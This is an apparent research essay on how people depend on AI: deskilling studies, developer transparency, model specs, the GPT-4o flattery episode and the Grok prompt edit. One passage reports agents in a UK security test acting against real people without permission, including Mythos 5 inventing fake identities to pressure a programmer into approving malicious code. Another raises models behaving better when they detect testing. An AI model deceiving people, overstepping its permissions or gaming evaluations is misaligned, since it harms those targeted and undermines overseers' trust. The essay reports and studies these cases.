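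The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin report an effect size of 0.74, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as somebody at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

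The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may simply have been more interested in Trio.

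Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the quiz measured failure to learn a new skill. It provides little evidence about whether AI makes programmers forget what they already know.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found a similar effect among about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose version of the chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practised without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises these results.

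Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI that week.

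Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Leaving out students who admitted doing so reduces the effect to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

One explanation for the different results is that students used AI in different ways. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61 per cent of those who used it worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9 per cent had it do the work for them. They also spent as long on the task as everyone else, and used more of that time for reading and searching. Students doing homework, by contrast, can use AI to finish early.

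There is evidence that many do. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent, again relative to graph problems. For a student who previously had a 70 per cent chance, that would mean about 64 per cent:

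Odds before: 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33

Odds after: 2.33 × 0.75 = 1.75

Chance after: 1.75 ÷ 2.75 = 64 per cent

On unsupervised tests the same odds rose by 85 per cent. Worse teaching would have lowered results on both kinds of test, so AI is the most likely cause. But Rismanchian and colleagues had no record of which students used AI, and their data are compatible with a fall of 2 to 44 per cent in the supervised odds.

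Experiments on learning with AI have had better results overall than the best-known ones suggest. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised studies and found that AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of these studies tested tools designed for teaching, and the average may be too high if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Fan cites a pooled analysis of mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias.

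Results for adults at work are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes report that using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without AI, but not that of junior lawyers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adults used AI to work out what had gone wrong in a business, then explained it without AI as if their boss had just asked. Those with less education kept some of the benefit. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people who played a board game with AI finished with an average of 27 discs, compared with 22 for 100 people who played without it. The group that had used AI had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people's skills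 neither improved nor declined after they used AI.

### Giving up sooner

People may skip a task even when they are able to do it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. One group worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which they could skip without penalty.

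| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. Weaker participants in the AI group could reach three by copying answers, so the rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. When the researchers instead tested everyone before the practice began, the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

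Skipping could explain about half of the gap in each experiment, if people would have solved the extra problems they skipped. The rest probably reflects missed practice, since the other group had just worked through similar problems by themselves. Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, and people might try harder when their job does. Liu and colleagues did not retest anyone later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

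### Refusing to work without AI

Programmers' reluctance to work without AI disrupted a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models (METR, 2026). METR had found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower in early 2025, and it began the new study that August to see whether this had changed. The 57 developers, who typically had ten years' experience, submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

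Another developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR paid $50 an hour, so this person could have earned $1,000 for doing such a task without AI and $100 with it. The extra $900 was evidently not enough to make up for eighteen more hours of work.

These developers had programmed for years before AI agents existed, and most could presumably still do the work. Their refusals are still evidence of dependence, because they indicate how much people expect to lose without AI. Those expectations may be wrong, since METR warns that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. METR also paid less than the $150 an hour it had offered in the earlier study, which probably put some people off. To measure reluctance properly, researchers could offer people randomly chosen pay rates for work without AI and record how many accept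 each rate.

METR's results show how refusals can distort a study. It estimated that AI saved 18 per cent of the time for ten developers who had taken part in the earlier study and 4 per cent for 47 new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning. The researchers had to recruit from another platform and check recordings of people's screens. If the people who find it hardest to work without AI refuse to take part or break the rules, studies will tend to underestimate how much users depend on AI.

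### Before and after in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after.

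According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. This fall of six percentage points matters because patients whose adenomas are missed may later develop cancer.

But the patients may have changed as well. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 40 per cent of high-risk patients and 16 per cent of low-risk ones, and that half of all patients are high-risk:

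Before: 0.50 × 40 + 0.50 × 16 = 28 per cent

Once the AI arrives, doctors use it for many of the high-risk patients, so only a quarter of those they examine without it are high-risk:

After: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 16 = 22 per cent

In this invented example, the detection rate falls as much as it did in Poland, even though every doctor is as skilled as before. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection after AI arrived when they adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Anything else that changed in those months could also have contributed. If researchers chose at random which doctors got AI, and later tested all of them without it on similar patients, such changes would affect both groups about equally.

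A larger Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
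|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' gain while they had AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in that group between the periods before and after they had AI. This study did not assign AI at random either, and it lasted long enough for less experienced doctors to improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

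The two studies may both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, and cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of searching less widely, and could recover in time. A hospital would still need to plan for the first weeks after losing its AI.

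Learning with AI may even help new doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. However, the study included only six doctors and did not assign the training at random.

Detection rates also measure only part of what a professional does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research finding that pilots' manual flying skills largely survive automation, but their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next declines. A test of what people can do without AI should therefore include a failure for them to diagnose and respond to.

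### Deskilled but free to switch

A doctor who could no longer find polyps without AI would not necessarily depend on the company that made her system, because her hospital could buy another one. Pedersen and colleagues tested a device that Medtronic sells, and cite a comparison that found only minor differences between manufacturers' systems. Similarly, the content creator in the diary study preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok, another company's chatbot, rather than ask a person.

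People in these experiments were not offered another developer's AI when they lost their own. The experiments therefore measure what users would lose if all AI disappeared. Users would lose at most that much if one developer withdrew and they could switch to another.

The firm with £10m of AI-aided work a year, described earlier, shows how far apart these losses can be. Its staff lose 40 per cent of the value of the work when they do it by hand. Suppose that their skills fade until they lose 60 per cent:

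| What the firm can turn to | Year's loss with current skills | Year's loss with faded skills |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good AI after four weeks | £0.31m | £0.46m |
| Only unaided staff | £4.00m | £6.00m |

Fading skills cost the firm £2m if no AI is available, but only £150,000 if it can switch to another developer, because its staff then have to cover only the four weeks of switching. A firm that expects to find another supplier therefore has little financial reason to keep its staff in practice. It has even less reason if staff might take their skills to another employer, which *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes in a mathematical model of how firms prepare for AI failures. Even if each firm chooses sensibly for itself, too few people could be able to do the work if several developers failed at once.

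## Who understands the systems

A doctor who can still write a good discharge letter herself could manage without the AI. But while she uses it, she has to rely on other people to tell her whether its drafts are usually sound and, if a draft leaves out a drug, to explain why.

Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a person A who has evidence for a claim, and a person B who has none but has good reason to think that A does. B's reasons concern A's research and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig thinks B is still rational to accept the claim, because somebody who insisted on checking everything personally would run out of time and end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

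A layperson can usually check an expert only by asking another expert, which makes the chain of trust longer. The chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These problems matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments.

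The doctor in Groningen can ultimately rely on the eight clinicians who compared the AI's drafts with doctors' letters to tell her whether the drafts are as complete. But there may be nobody who can tell her why one draft left out a drug.

### Programs that nobody understands

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, warned about large programs that no single person or small team understood as a whole. Teams built these programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anybody used them. Nobody could say which rules lay behind a decision, and any large change was likely to break something. Rosenberg and Weizenbaum's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, which MIT put online in 2023, argues that the less people can understand a system,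 the more they have to trust it.

A lecture from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates Weizenbaum's point with the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

The programs that worried Weizenbaum consisted of instructions that people had written, so a patient team could in principle have read them. Nobody writes a modern model's weights by hand, so its builders may not fully understand it even when it is new and none of them has left.

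Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts and sometimes trace the steps that lead to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The methods have improved since, but as of late 2026 nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works.

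Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about this. It singles out OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first standard release for which a developer reported how much the chain of thought helps people or software monitor the model. Reading the chain of thought helps catch misbehaviour, but the text may leave out something that influenced the answer.

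### Making, predicting and repairing a model

Understanding a model can mean knowing how its developer made it, predicting what it will do, or being able to repair or rebuild it. Who can do each of these depends on how much the developer releases. Developers of fully open models publish the training code and either the training data or enough information for others to reproduce the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
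|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how the developer made it | The developer's staff | Mostly the developer's staff | Anyone who studies the published material |
| Can predict what it will do | Developer and outside testers, in part | Anyone who tests it, in part | Anyone who tests it, in part |
| Can repair it by changing the weights | The developer | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Anyone with the skill and hardware |
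| Can rebuild it from the start | The developer | The developer | Anyone with the skill and enough computing power |

Developers have their smallest advantage in predicting what their systems will do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes what the institute found when it reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code, but the attempt failed.

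The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and it accepts that this set-up partly enabled the behaviour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested, in which case their good results are weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Anthropic has the weights and the training records, but these have not settled the question.

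A customer who finds a fault in a closed model can reword the prompt, but only the developer can change the weights. With an open-weight model, the customer can retrain its own copy. Rebuilding a model is expensive. IBM puts the total cost of its small Granite 3 8B at $10 million, and a frontier model costs far more. Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer access it. Dong and colleagues cite a study of 85 research projects that relied on OpenAI's models. The study fully reproduced none of them, partly because OpenAI had withdrawn some of the models.

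### What developers disclose

The best-known measure of how much outsiders can learn about foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on, is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. A company gets one point for each question it answers in enough detail.

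| Part of the index | Questions | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model | 34 | 9.2 | How much computing power did the final training run use? |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | Did the developer test for risks before release and publish the results? |
| Use and its effects | 36 | 17.8 | Which five businesses use the model most? |

Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

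The average score on the index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. OpenAI and Anthropic each got at most three of the 34 points for explaining how they made their models. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to show what its model could do, so a high test result might partly reflect memorised answers.

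The index also matters for measuring dependence, because developers have the best records of who uses their models. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. On average, companies earned 25 per cent of the available points for questions about usage data and 29 per cent for questions about who uses the models and for what.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the latest fall is partly due to harder questions. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. The companies changed too. All 14 in 2024 had agreed to submit reports, but six of those included in 2025 had not. OpenAI's score still fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five, although they also faced the new questions. The evidence of a real decline is clearer for AI21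 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 did not.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same 24 questions about training to successive models, which avoided the problem of changing questions. It made 24 comparisons between a model and the one before it, across ten open-weight and fully open families. Disclosure fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta's Llama went from 10 points to 6 and then 8, and DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3. A lost point means the newer model's documents lacked the information, although Meta or DeepSeek may never have withdrawn the older documents.

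Across the 41 models in the study, open-weight models averaged 5 points out of 24 and fully open models averaged 16. Some of this gap exists by definition, because Islam and Zaman used the release of code and data both to sort the models and to score them. Still, the low open-weight average shows that a hospital that downloads a model's weights may know little about how the model was trained.

### What a transparency score misses

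A transparency score measures what a company has published. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores developers on what they disclose after a model's release, warns that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A high score doesn't prove that a company understands its model or that the model is safe. In the Transparency Index, for example, a developer can earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming the company that has it.

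The index also gives every question the same weight. All 13 companies got a point for publishing their terms of use, which reveal much less to a customer about a model than its training data would. Scores partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

Scores also depend on which questions the researchers ask and which model they choose. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, includes 21 questions about the documentation expected under the European Union's AI Act. The average score across 39 models was 64 per cent of the available points. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models got 74 per cent, more than twice the company's score in the Transparency Index, which assessed its closed model o3.

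*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) suggests starting with who needs the information and what they will decide with it. The suggestion is sensible, though Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it. A hospital, for example, mainly needs to know when a model will change and what it gets wrong. All 13 companies in the index published a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon and Meta, did not say how they number versions and retire old ones. A safety researcher might need the training data or early access to the model, which no public report provides.

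### Who may test an unreleased model

Outside testers can check some of what developers say if the developers give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute had usually tested leading models before release. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations had received access. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than ordinary models, and Anthropic released it only to approved partners.

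On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. By 11 October the US government had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

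The institute could do nothing about either decision. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as a form of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of their government. When the government changed its mind, it allowed the companies to share models again but did not require them to.

Testers also rely on what a company's own researchers are allowed to tell them. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher after she discusses its models with an outside tester. The developer says she broke its rules on sensitive information, and she says talking to testers was part of her job.

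Outsiders could not tell which of the two accounts was right without seeing her messages and the rules. Either way, colleagues who were unsure what they were allowed to say would probably tell testers less.

### The truck factor

A company may own a model's weights while only a few of its engineers know how to repair them. Software engineers measure the risk of depending on so few people with the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, for a project to stall. In 2016, Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects and found that it was one or two for about two-thirds of them.

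Suppose that five engineers at an invented laboratory look after the four things it needs to train a model:

| What the laboratory needs | Who can repair it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Ana, Ben |
| Training code | Ana, Chloe |
| Post-training | Ben, Chloe |
| Chip cluster | Dev, Eve |

If the project stalls as soon as nobody can repair one of the four, the truck factor is two. For example, if Ana and Ben both left, nobody would understand the training data.

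Researchers often use a milder rule, under which a project stalls when more than half of its parts have nobody left who understands them. No two departures would stall this project. But if Ana, Ben and Chloe all left, three of the four parts would have nobody who understands them, so the truck factor is three.

Hiring ten more cluster specialists would not change either result. A team can therefore have a large staff and still have a small truck factor. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to the theory that their results might require.

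To calculate the truck factor of a frontier laboratory, a researcher would need a list of everything essential to training and running its models, and the names of the people who can repair each part. Records of code changes are a start, but AI now writes much of the code, so the person who submitted it may not understand it. Records of past failures would be better because they show who fixed them. The laboratory could also run drills in which an expert stays away for two weeks while colleagues try to solve a problem in her area.

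No frontier laboratory publishes information about who understands its systems. In the Transparency Index, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed even how they organised the teams behind their main models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether customers of OpenAI or Anthropic depend on a handful of engineers or on an organisation that could replace any of them.

The truck factor also doesn't measure how likely people are to leave together. A rival might hire a whole team, or a government might bar some of its members from the work. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. If Ana and Ben were both foreign nationals, a similar order could stop work on the training data in one day.

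Engineers who leave a laboratory for a rival take much of their knowledge with them. Their departure may harm the laboratory more than its customers, because customers who can switch to the rival may still benefit from that knowledge.

### Aircraft, medicines and AI

People have long trusted experts they can't check. Few passengers could inspect a jet engine and few patients could judge a drug trial, but Hardwig would call them rational to rely on people who can. Even experts don't always know exactly why something works. Experience and trials had shown that patients given general anaesthetics lost consciousness and usually woke up safely, so doctors used the drugs for more than a century without agreeing on how they worked. By the same reasoning, a hospital doesn't need to know why an AI model writes a good letter if careful tests show that it does.

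This is a good reply to anyone who thinks users should never rely on a system its builders can't explain. But patients don't have to trust only the company that sells a drug. A medicines regulator can demand confidential trial data and refuse to approve the drug, and aviation authorities have similar powers over aircraft. The public still depends on experts, as Hardwig says it must, but these experts do not profit from the sale.

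The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies to offer their models, and it can't stop a release. The EU's AI Act goes further. It has placed duties on developers since August 2025, with penalties since August 2026, but developers don't need approval to release a general-purpose model. Wan and colleagues say that the Act requires little disclosure to the public.

Certification can fail when the certifier relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators could have the same problem, because many of the people with the necessary knowledge work for the developers.

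Testing AI models is also harder in some respects than testing medicines. A tablet from the chemist is the same as the one in the trial, but developers replace their models every year or two, and customers run them with different prompts and tools. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A certificate would therefore have to specify the version and its permitted uses, and somebody would have to keep checking the model after its release.

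*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes giving outsiders a better view by having evaluators work inside developers or by setting up an independent verification body. Either could examine unpublished training records and unreleased models. But if a developer could end their access whenever it disliked their findings, they would be in much the same position as the UK institute in September 2026.

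## How far the designers' choices reach

Even a customer with a secure supply depends on the people who decide how the model behaves. They write down how they want it to behave, train it to do so, add a system prompt, and choose the default settings.

### From a written rule to an answer

OpenAI first published its written rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and people from several departments approve each update. OpenAI also collects public comments but decides for itself what to do with them.

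The Spec sorts rules by who may override them. A few are fixed, so the model should refuse to help build a bomb whoever asks. Most are defaults. Users can shift the model's tone just by the way they write, but they have to ask explicitly for it to drop its default of objectivity.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised these rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should work out what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, software developers direct their own applications within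 them, and users direct the model's work within both.

Despite the new headings, the revision left this order of authority fundamentally unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. However, users can now override the previously fixed instruction to control the side effects of the model's actions. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, including all or part of the sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, but only OpenAI's opinion affects the model, whether or not readers agree with him.

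Revising the Spec doesn't change a model's answers until training reflects the revision. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and it acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow the October version. Training can also teach a model something the Spec discourages, or fail to prepare it for an unfamiliar situation. To measure the revision's effect, a researcher would have to ask models from before and after it the same questions, and even then other changes in training could explain the differences.

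The later steps differ in how much effort they take and how deeply they affect the model. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare them in a paper on how developers and governments could misuse these methods for censorship:

| What the builders change | Access they need | Computing power | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The whole training process | Very high | Fundamental, since a model can't repeat facts it never met |
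| Post-training | The weights | Moderate to high | Lasting, though further training can undo it |
| System prompt and filters | The running service | Little or moderate | Superficial and easy to change |

Within minutes, one person with access to the system prompt can change the answers everyone gets. A change in training takes longer and involves more people, but they may not foresee its effects.

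### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training. At this stage the model writes answers, the developer scores them using several signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

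An invented example shows how that can tip the balance. Suppose the developer's main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the score, the candid answer wins:

Candid: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

Flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main signal.

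OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem, and none of them measured flattery specifically. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' approval and released the update.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced it. But users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had agreed that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The Decoder (2025) reported that free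 users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

The episode of flattery by ChatGPT lasted about five days, and only OpenAI could end it. Users could tell ChatGPT to stop, but only if they recognised the flattery. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a launch over problems of this kind even when its measurements look good. It has not estimated how many people acted on bad advice that weekend, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

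### The edit to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on his social network X. According to xAI's own account, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, somebody changed Grok's system prompt on 14 May 2025 to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

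The replies were so far off topic that users noticed the same day, and the replies stopped after a few hours. xAI reversed the edit and said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident that February.

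Ball and Hackemann cite Grok's South Africa replies as an example of a developer deliberately promoting its owner's politics. xAI did not name the person responsible and has published too little for outsiders to tell which of the two accounts is right. Either way, one edit changed the answers for everyone who used Grok on X.

xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each change, IT-Online reported. This helps if the published prompt is the one in use, but it reveals nothing about training. A more careful edit would also have been harder to spot. If Grok had made the same claims only when people asked about South Africa, far fewer users would have seen them, and those who did might have taken them for the model's ordinary answer.

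### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested online, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had come to think of it as a friend. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

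The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI could reverse the decision, because users had no copy of the model. Hospitals such as the one in Groningen could still reach it through Azure, so customers lost access on different dates.

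OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users had not been able to choose it since August, so if the figure counts them, the share among people who had the choice was higher. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that is half a million people. Newer models were better at most tasks, so these users probably lost little that benchmarks measure. They missed the way GPT-4o answered, and the best substitute for that depends on each user's taste.

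### When different models are wrong together

A user who distrusts one developer's choices can consult another developer's model. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), published before ChatGPT existed, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems built from the same components, such as training data, tend to fail the same people. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, while sharing an underlying model had mixed results.

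The usual test compares how often models fail together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

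both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 20 per cent, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 20% |

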